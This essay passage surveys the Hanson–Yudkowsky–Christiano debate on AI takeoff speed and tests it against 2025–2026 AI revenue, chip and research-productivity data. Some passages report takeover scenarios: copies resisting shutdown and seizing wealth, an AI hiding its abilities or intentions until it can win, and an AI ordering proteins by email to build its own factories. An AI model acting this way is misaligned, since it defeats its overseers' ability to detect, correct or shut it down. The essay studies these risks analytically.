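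Shulman used this against Hanson the next day. In Hanson's economy, owners would regularly shut down millions of copies when better-trained ones replaced them. Either the copies would resist, and might seize their owners' wealth, he argued, or the owners would have powerful means of control, which could also be used to take over the world. Hanson listed several ways to prevent revolts, including tracking devices that disable a body when its owner reclaims it, and a promise of cheap retirement in a slow virtual world. He denied that these came close to what a world dictatorship would need. Shulman asked what probability Hanson gave to a Stalinist government project with a six-month lead, and Hanson replied without giving a number.

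Much of their disagreement was about war. Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked him to imagine choices by people who thought war unlikely. He also cited psychological research showing that people picture distant events in abstract terms, which he suspected made them too ready to expect a final conflict with a united enemy. Shulman said he did not consider peace impossible. He worried that states hold back from war partly because they can trade with and tax other people, a reason that would vanish once human labour was worth less than the cost of living. He wanted treaties backed by inspections. Miller feared that the United States and China would each race ahead carelessly, even though both would prefer to go slowly.

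Leakage does not protect against a government that wins by force before rivals can copy what it has. Hanson gave a sensible economic reason to doubt that a profitable company would keep everything, but his answer to the claim that a state would seize the company depended on how peaceful he expected states to be.

### Critical mass

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his side as a question about the return a mind gets from investing thought in improving its own thinking. He distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, noting that Hanson's growth model includes machines that do human work but not machines that are smarter than people and invent even smarter ones.

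To explain the idea of a return, he used the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new fissions each fission causes is called k. When k is below 1, the reaction dies down. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

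Yudkowsky described three possible futures in these terms:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain in performance needs exponentially more computing, so millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve little more than one.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in today's economy. AI gradually takes over more work, growth rises to a doubling every month to a year, and no single system does more than a small part of the research. He attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
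- In an "explosion", an AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing computer time. It does not need to wait for new chip factories.

The remark about chip factories connects the nuclear comparison to Hanson's point about inputs. Gains that need new factories are like delayed neutrons, because they allow growth only as fast as the factories can be built, while gains from better software on existing machines are like prompt neutrons, because they don't have to wait for construction. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI improves in total but disagree about whether one system could pull away, because they disagree about how much of the improvement can happen before anything has to be built.

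In the paper's story, the AI also gets around the need for existing factories. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the results to build its own molecular factories. Each of these steps is a separate assumption. Yudkowsky supported high returns by citing human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He called that summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also asked each side to write down its assumed curve of returns so that historical evidence could rule some out. This partly answers Hanson's 2008 complaint that the theory made no contact with data.

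### Hanson's restatement of 2023

Hanson restated his position in 2023, and Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's worries, quoted it at length in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Hanson expected that if past trends continued, the economy would go through a transition lasting "roughly a decade" sometime in the next few centuries. After that it might double every few months or faster, and another such transition might follow within a year or two.

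| | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the transition | a few years | roughly a decade |
| Doubling time afterwards | a week to a month | a few months or faster |
| Likely cause | brain emulation | AI, perhaps emulations, perhaps stranger minds |

Both changes weaken the numerical argument against Hanson. With doublings every three months, a year's lead gives a 16-fold advantage instead of a 4,000-fold one. He thought a decade would be enough for ordinary software testing to reveal whether AI systems were serving their owners.

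He still thought it unlikely that one small venture would outgrow the world. The venture would have to find one extremely powerful innovation and keep every rival from using it during the explosion. Its system would have to be better than others at nearly everything that matters, manage huge internal coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. He knew of no case in which one tiny part of the world had suddenly wiped out all the rest. He also pointed out that alarm about automation had flared up roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s and had been mistaken each time. But adding conditions lowers the odds only if they are fairly independent, and a system far smarter than its rivals would probably also be good at coordinating itself.

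Shapira made that reply, and argued that a superintelligence could build a productive economy from scratch without the human one. He also asked what rule allows a forecaster to extend growth trends to AI at all. Nobody would use the usual length of economic transitions to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, because a bomb works by releasing energy. A forecaster must understand how the bomb works to know that the trend does not apply, and that understanding makes the trend unnecessary.

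This argument sharpens Yudkowsky's earlier point about Hanson's list, but it goes too far. Hanson did have a rule, which was to apply growth economics to systems whose power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge. That rule excludes a bomb but arguably includes AI. A trend can also be useful when causal reasoning leaves a very wide range of answers, as it does with returns on self-improvement.

In the comments under the post, one reader objected that Shapira could not use superintelligence to explain why an AI's owners failed to notice its early growth, because the system becomes superintelligent only after that growth. Another answered that AI companies had no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic cut-off that would stop a training run. The second reader also worried that if a careful company paused, impatient employees might leave and take the new design to a less careful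 one. Hanson had counted on such leaks to keep any one group from dominating, but they would also make it harder for the leader to slow down.

When the two men later debated in public, Hanson said that the spread of innovations matters more for growth than their invention, and that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow faster than the whole. Shapira replied that an innovation spreads inside one AI in under a millisecond, so by Hanson's own reasoning such a system should outgrow an economy of separate firms. This argument holds only for innovations the system can make itself or copy from outside. While the system still gets 99% of its progress from the rest of the world, Yudkowsky's calculation for Engelbart's team applies to it too, and even a large improvement in its own research adds very little to its overall progress.

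## Christiano's four-year doubling test

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on an observation that would show which of them was right. Paul Christiano, who took over as the leading gradualist, proposed one in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and called this a slow takeoff. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

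The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would pass, because output would also double over any four-year period that included the one-year doubling. Three made-up histories illustrate the test.

| | Gradual | Sharp | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Growth in year 2 | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Growth in year 3 | 25% | 20% | 3% |
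| Growth in year 4 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Output after four years | 2.37 times | 1.98 times | 1.13 times |
| Growth in year 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Result | slow takeoff | fast takeoff, narrowly | fast takeoff |

The sharp history misses the four-year doubling by about 1% of output. If growth in its first two years had been 6% instead of 5%, it would have counted as a slow takeoff. People in the gradual and sharp histories would have had much the same experience in years 3 and 4, so a result this close to the threshold means little.

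A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, four times the pace of the decades after 1950, when the world economy grew fastest. The word "slow" has therefore drawn criticism. *AI Takeoff* lists a 2024 post by Raemon whose title calls "slow" takeoff a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually". By "slow", Christiano meant that AI would have a larger effect on the world before superintelligence arrived. His example of a fast takeoff was growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

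### Why he expected an early doubling

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy. Competition should make this more likely, because if a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, someone could have profited six months earlier by raising half as much and training a weaker system.

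The rest of Christiano's case consists of replies to arguments for a sudden jump, many of which appear in the transcript of a later debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). One argument is that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make them far better at both. He expected AI companies, which do try to make their systems useful, to pick up such easy gains early. On self-improvement, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He also thought that today's AI is slow to deploy, that very powerful AI would be fast to deploy, and that systems in between would take an intermediate time.

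These arguments support two separate claims, that AI will become useful gradually and that the economy will absorb it quickly enough for output to double. If only the first is true, the takeoff still counts as fast under the test. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### What he kept from Hanson

Like Hanson, Christiano expected acceleration to be spread across many competing organisations, and he expected AI to earn a great deal of money before it could give anyone decisive power. He dropped Hanson's focus on brain emulation, and his test works for any technology. He also replaced Hanson's discrete growth modes with continuous hyperbolic growth.

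That second change matters to the test. On a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the first four-year doubling ends about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. Hanson's forecast is less clearly slow, although Christiano considered him a central example of a slow-takeoff proponent. The table uses Hanson's CES formula, starting from growth of 3.5% a year, to show the factor by which output would grow in the four years before the first one-year doubling. A factor below 2 means a fast takeoff.

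| Doubling time in the new mode | If the shift is as gradual as industry's (power 0.094) | If it is as sharp as farming's (power 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |
| 1 month | 2.0 times | 1.15 times |
| 3 months | 5.6 times | 1.15 times |
| 5 months | 9 times | 1.2 times |

Hanson's published estimate of about two weeks is a fast takeoff in both columns. His later range of a week to a month reaches the threshold for slow takeoff only at the one-month end. The estimates of one to five months, which fit growth since 2000 better, would count as slow takeoff only if the next transition resembles industry. Christiano's definition therefore mostly classifies the forecasts of Hanson, the leading gradualist in 2008, as fast takeoff.

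Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. He found only two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 B.C. without an earlier doubling in four thousand years, and it seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 B.C. without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution was not one of these cases, so it was slow by this measure. The result agrees with Hanson's fitted powers, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both rely largely on DeLong's estimates.

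### A small sector that grows fast

Christiano allowed that a takeoff could look abrupt from outside. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and one or two years later it adds about 10.

Suppose the automated sector grows by 50% a year and everything else by 3%. Total growth is then 7.7% in the first year after the sector reaches a tenth of output, 12% in the third and 19% in the fifth. The first four-year doubling of output ends about six and a half years after the starting point. Output never doubles within one year, because even the automated sector doesn't grow that fast. The takeoff can be fast only if the sector's own growth speeds up a great deal.

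A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* addresses how quickly AI output would have to grow for a takeoff to be fast by Christiano's test. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first year in which the total doubles is the one in which AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. If human output grows by 3% a year, the takeoff becomes fast once AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year, or doubles in less than about seven months.

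Machines and people are not perfect substitutes, and Christiano thought that how much they actually depend on each other, along with the numbers involved, made a fast takeoff unlikely. He didn't publish the calculation in that comment, but he thought a serious discussion of takeoff should probably focus on these factors. Bottlenecks could also make a fast takeoff more likely, though. If a few missing abilities hold back output for years and a new system supplies them all at once, growth could jump from a low level.

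### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section on 14 September 2021, and Christiano then joined him for a long online conversation. MIRI (2021), Yudkowsky's institute, published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky called it "disingenuous" to say that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the impact later relative to today. He also rejected the picture of growth at 3,000% a year, and expected growth to stay around 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If converting the solar system into something else over a few days counted as a one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

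His reason was that output depends on what governments allow as well as on technology. He said that designing a vaccine took about a day and getting approval to sell it took years. Governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more houses, but they forbid both, so he expected them to forbid AI systems from building houses too. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Astral Codex Ten adds that an AI expecting people to shut it down has a reason to hide its abilities until it can win, which would keep output below what those abilities allow.

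National accounts also value software that a company writes for its own use at roughly what it cost to make. A laboratory could therefore have a system capable of transforming the world but, until it sold or used the results, add little more to measured output than its spending on salaries, chips and power.

Christiano replied that regulation everywhere was unlikely, and that there were many things to improve besides houses and medicines, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He expected investors to spend trillions of dollars on AI research, compared with perhaps $10 billion a year in 2021. Google already made up about 1% of the American economy, and he pictured it and its peers growing to between 10% and 20%, so AI could have a very large effect on output without reaching every industry.

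Christiano also argued against the idea of a system that acts without warning. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point when it works as fast as they do. If people take a year to double the quality of AI systems, AI that works equally fast would cut the next doubling to perhaps six months and the one after to three. He saw no reason for the handover to wait until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. Likewise, if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have taken off first.

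Yudkowsky thought that being almost good enough often achieves almost nothing. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would wait to strike until it could hide all of them. Similarly, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Heavy investment in a field did not reassure him either, because the Wright brothers flew while others spent far more on transport, and about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, while companies spent billions on other software. Christiano attributed AlphaGo to a shift from individual programmers to a well-funded laboratory, and he did not expect such a shift to recur once the industry was spending trillions on the problem.

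Both men argued from selected examples that support different conclusions. Christiano's reply is strongest for abilities that companies already pay to improve, such as writing code. It is weaker for deception, which has no market, and for anything that companies may build but not use. He conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

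### What output statistics can reveal

Christiano suggested betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic. He said that growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's forecast, although it was also compatible with his own view. But Yudkowsky could win this bet only if the world ended, so they agreed to work on better terms. Three months later they bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, though Astral Codex Ten had trouble explaining how this related to takeoff.

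A four-year doubling of world output would settle the question in Christiano's favour while people could still act, but a fast takeoff would become evident only during the first one-year doubling, or never, if nobody survived to measure output. Until one of those events, 3% annual growth is consistent with both views.

Yudkowsky sketched a case that meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff but gives people no practice in controlling a later, more dangerous AI system. A persuasive language model floods social media and wins voters over to open borders and more housing, which doubles world output within four years. A separate laboratory then builds a far more general system that ends the world.

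The test would also give its result late. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagined American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. An observer would start to suspect a new growth mode only at the end of the 7-year doubling, and the commenter feared that by then it might be too late to change course.

Forecasters have become less confident that the four-year doubling will come first. Astral Codex Ten reported that the Metaculus estimate was 69% in early 2022, down about four points after the debate. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) showed 57% in April 2025, from 221 forecasters. In October 2025, the page for Kiely's related question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), still gave 57% for Christiano's test, but only 43% for any four-year doubling before 2050.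 The figures are compatible if the 57% mainly reflects what would happen in a takeoff, whenever it came, rather than the chance of one by 2050.

The test does not measure economic concentration. If one company took most of the profit from a four-year doubling, the takeoff would still count as slow. Christiano himself pictures a handful of technology companies making up 10% to 20% of the American economy, which is already far more concentrated than the many small producers that industrialised Britain.

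## The AI industry since 2023 as a possible new growth mode

Hanson's model suggests that a new growth mode should be visible before it changes total output, as a small sector already growing at roughly the economy's future rate, like coal in Britain. By Hanson's definition, the sector also keeps growing at that rate after it dominates the economy. In 2000 he thought it suggestive that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades. The companies that now sell access to AI models are a stronger candidate, because their sales have grown faster than that and their products do some of the work people do.

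### Revenue growth in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, often report their revenue as a run rate. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who collects these announcements, companies typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. A run rate can therefore mislead if that month is unusual.

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Willison took the first three run rates for 2026 from Anthropic's announcements, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the July figure, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026) gives the last two.

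| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | – |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | 1.8 months |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | about 2 months |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about 5 months |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | about 16 months |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | about 5 months |

*The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) shows the same slowdown, with monthly revenue growth falling from 88% in February to 4% in September. At the February rate, revenue doubles in 33 days, so for a few weeks one company was growing almost as fast as Hanson had said the whole world economy would. By September its doubling time was about a year and a half.

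OpenAI's figures are less certain because the company has not published accounts. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Later reports contradict this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives $10 billion for the three months to September. If September had run at $70 billion a year, it would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August, a run rate of about $25 billion. But in August the company's co-founder Greg Brockman told staff that the run rate was $40 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, which fits the quarterly figure much better.

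If Anthropic's annual revenue is $81 billion and OpenAI's is $50 billion, the two companies together take in $131 billion a year. That is about 0.11% of world product, which is roughly $120 trillion at market prices. A year earlier their share was below 0.02%.

### Six and a half doublings

A sector with 0.11% of world product has to grow about 90-fold, or 6.5 doublings, to reach 10%. How long this would take depends on the projected growth rate.

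| Pace | Doubling time | Time to reach 10% of today's world product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in February 2026 | 33 days | 7 months |
| Both companies, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 4.8 months | 2.6 years |
| Stock of AI chips | 7 months | 3.8 years |
| OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 | 7.6 months | 4.1 years |
| Anthropic in September 2026 | 18 months | nearly 10 years |

The chip figure is an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

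Most of these growth rates, if sustained, would make AI a tenth of the economy by the early 2030s, and world growth would have to speed up soon afterwards. But the same extrapolation would have given absurd answers for most young industries, because, as Hanson noted, processes that grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down.

Anthropic's accounts show several reasons for its slowdown. Usage-based payments make up 83% of its revenue, according to The Irish Times, so customers can cut their spending immediately. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that companies have begun to limit how much AI their engineers use. Meta and Microsoft, which had become huge customers, are pushing staff towards in-house tools. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that price cuts and discounts also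 reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

The supply of computing also limits growth. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48% of its sales on computing. At that ratio, $70.7 billion would support about $147 billion of revenue, less than twice the October run rate. The company can buy more computing at short notice, but this costs significantly more and was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. Better software could also get more out of each chip. Still, the computing already on order suggests that revenue will double roughly once in the coming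 year, after doubling more than three times in the past year.

The other problem is that world product measures value added, not revenue. A company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. When a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays a cloud company $48 of that for computing, Anthropic has added at most $52. This makes little difference to the forecast, because halving the sector's share adds only one more doubling, which takes five months at the past year's pace.

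A more serious doubt is whether AI sales add to total output at first. If a company replaces $100 of programming work with $20 of AI, the AI sector grows by $20, but world product rises only when the programmers find other work or the company uses its savings to produce more. Revenue can also understate the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users benefit by substantially more than the companies earn in revenue.

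The stock of chips fits Hanson's definition better than revenue does because it has grown more steadily. Its doubling time of seven months is longer than any figure Hanson published in 2008, and somewhat longer than the one to five months his method gives when it starts from growth since 2000. But chips produce nothing until someone has a use for them, so the revenue slowdown still matters.

### What has reached the rest of the economy

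So far, the effect on total growth is too small to see. The two companies' combined annualized revenue rose by about $89 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Even if every dollar counted as new output, that would be less than 0.08% of world product. The IMF expects world growth to be lower in 2026 than in 2025.

Companies that buy AI mostly report no effect either. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no impact on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That output gain would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, far less than Christiano's four-year doubling requires.

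Use of a technology can rise much faster than revenue or output. According to Hindustan Times, daily use of OpenAI's programming tool Codex rose tenfold within about three months of early August, while the company's annual revenue run rate rose from $40 billion to $50 billion. Codex is only one product, and new users on cheap or free plans would explain part of the gap. But if use grows this much faster than sales, a forecaster who watches sales could underrate the change, as contemporaries could have with British cotton.

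*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI-testing organisation METR and eight co-authors, suggests another reason why output might lag. They distinguish the "narrow" abilities that help to improve AI software from the "broad" ones that raise output elsewhere. Computers already beat people at many tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster. AI could therefore speed up its own improvement while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or a building site. In that case, world output would grow only slightly faster even if research inside the AI companies were accelerating sharply.

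### How strong the research loop is

Cunningham and his co-authors also tried to measure whether AI progress could now accelerate by itself, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing used for training held constant. Their calculation follows one round of the feedback loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They measure software progress by "algorithmic efficiency", meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given ability.

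- Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. On past trends, the index rises by about 4.5 points.
- Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, x.
- They assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year.

If x is about 15%, a rise of 4.5 points doubles research productivity, which doubles efficiency again, and the process sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that x has been about 9% since programming agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, which adds roughly 0.6 of another doubling to efficiency. The next round adds about 0.35, and the process fades after adding about 1.4 doublings in total.

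This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in one stage of training. A 2026 estimate, also listed in the paper, covers the whole process of building a model and gives a tenfold annual rise. Replacing three with ten, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimated in the paper. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal programming agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

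The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, is about 4 times. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and his co-authors find the size of these increases hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

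The calculation leaves out the economic loop, which they note already operates inside individual companies and could speed up AI even if the wider economy barely grew. For the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the important question is how much of that speed-up would stay with the company that started it.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI took in more than twice as much as Anthropic, judging by The Straits Times' report that OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the following year and Nolan's figure of $1.4 billion for Anthropic. A year later, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though the exact gap is uncertain because the two companies have counted revenue differently. Since then, Anthropic's growth has slowed and OpenAI has won back customers with new models and lower prices, although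 OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, which supports James Miller's point in the 2008 debate that a late starter with good prospects can raise enough money to catch up.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only about four months behind the best models overall in ability. How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast the industry or the economy is growing.

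| Doubling time | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 15 years (the economy Hanson described in 2008) | 1.6% |
| 7 months (AI chips) | 1.5 times |
| 4.8 months (revenue of both companies, past year) | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 2.3 weeks (one of Hanson's 2000 estimates) | about 190 times |

A four-month lead is currently less than one doubling, so it is smaller in doublings than Britain's 40-year lead over Germany. Hanson expected smaller leads among competitors who can learn from one another. A four-month lead would matter far more if the whole economy began to double every month.

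Suppliers have gained along with the leader, as Hanson also argued they would. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips, according to Hindustan Times. That is $37 billion a year, or nearly half of Anthropic's October run rate. Anthropic can withdraw at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Almost half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 went through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google, which builds competing models, was also among the companies buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately alongside its stock market listing. Hanson had recommended such cross-holdings to anyone worried about a single winner.

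Investors have now had to answer something like the question Hanson put to them in his UberTool story. If one company took a tenth of world product and kept Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, it would earn about $1.8 trillion a year. In November 2026, Anthropic offered shares at a price that valued it at about $1.4 trillion, including all stock options and restricted stock. Investors would be unlikely to sell at that price if they thought Anthropic was likely to soon outgrow the rest of the economy. However, they might expect a government to seize the company first, or expect money to matter little afterwards, so the price is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario than against an ordinary monopoly.

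Control is more concentrated than income. Under the structure Observer describes, Anthropic's seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust would elect most of the board. Google and Nvidia can profit from Anthropic's growth without having much say in what it does with its models.

### Keeping the gains inside

AI companies have started to hold back some of their strongest systems, which reduces leakage. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. One, Claude Mythos 5.2, is available only to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. The restriction is meant to prevent misuse, but it also stops most competitors from using the model or learning from its answers. Epoch's four-month gap cannot include models that a company uses only internally, so the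 true lead may be longer.

An AI system that does its developer's own research could widen the gap further, because the company would benefit before anyone outside could copy the system. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, but it found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. These findings are compatible, because if machines did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole would go only 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). Machines would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. The 26% is also Anthropic's own measurement, and the work Claude led may still have involved people.

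If such a loop became strong, Shulman's 2008 scenario, in which a project uses its copies for research instead of renting them out, would become more plausible. In 2026, Anthropic is selling as much as its computing capacity allows, partly because it needs the revenue to pay for that capacity, so Hanson's objection about lost rent still applies. The objection would matter less to a government, or to a company whose investors would fund research for years without sales.

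The leading AI companies may also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. A leader that slows alone gives rivals time to catch up. If all the leaders slow together, the gaps between them could stay the same, while developers outside the agreement come closer.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

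In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written shortly after the release of GPT-4, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn collected claims from the 2013 book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate that events had since tested. 1a3orn scored each claim by which man's followers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

| Matter in dispute | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Whether Cyc, the hand-coded store of everyday knowledge, was a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
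| Whether AI would arrive before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Whether AI systems could easily share what they had learned | Hanson |
| Whether one project's improvements would help others | Hanson |
| Whether algorithms mattered much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Whether AI could do without the knowledge people had accumulated | Unclear |
| Whether progress would come from a few big insights | Hanson, on one reading |

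Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson did a little better. Yudkowsky had thought that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. But the computing used in large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and performance rose with it. Yudkowsky had also expected AI designs to differ so much that improvements to one would not carry over to others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, and most developers now use variants of a single design, the transformer.

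The evidence on the value of human knowledge is mixed. The Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a success for his view. But language models, which are far more general than a Go program, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

The strongest objections come from reader comments and concern sharing. One reader said that averaging the weights of two trained models works for image generators but not for language models, which can learn from each other's output but cannot exchange internal knowledge. Companies also tend to train each new model without reusing the old one, which another reader thought would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky. These objections weaken the third row of the table but barely affect the fourth. Rivals can adopt a better training method even if they can't copy what a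 competitor's model has learned, and this copying of methods keeps leads short.

Another reader gave each man one clear win. Yudkowsky had been right that AI would come soon and be very general, and Hanson had been right about the importance of computing, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world. On this view it was still too early to judge most of the rest. Generality deserves more weight than 1a3orn's table gives it, because Hanson's picture of gradual progress relied on many specialised tools that would each need their own knowledge. (1a3orn looked for Yudkowsky's claim that simple designs would generalise well and couldn't find it stated clearly in the book.)

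More recent data also suggest that Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the importance of algorithms than the 2023 scoring implies. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on one basic measure of training fell 700-fold by 2026. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. Algorithms would then account for between two fifths and three fifths of the total gain, measured in doublings. Yudkowsky was still wrong that a small group could find better algorithms with little hardware. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models.

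All of these predictions concern the years before AI can do most research. Yudkowsky's main claim is about the period after that, when one system might find improvements faster than anyone could copy them. A good record on the earlier period supports Hanson's way of reasoning, but is only an indirect test of his under-1% estimate for a local takeoff.

### What ordinary growth cannot settle

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Jones would all expect near-normal world growth at this stage, so growth of about 3% cannot yet separate their forecasts.

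The forecasts start to differ when AI is a larger part of the economy. The two companies need 3.2 more doublings to reach 1% of world product, which would take about 15 months at the past year's pace, or two years if their revenue tripled annually. If a sector of that size kept tripling, it would add two percentage points to world growth in the following year, as long as its sales were new output. If sales growth falls to 20% or 30% a year before then, the AI industry will be one of many fast-growing sectors that slowed down.

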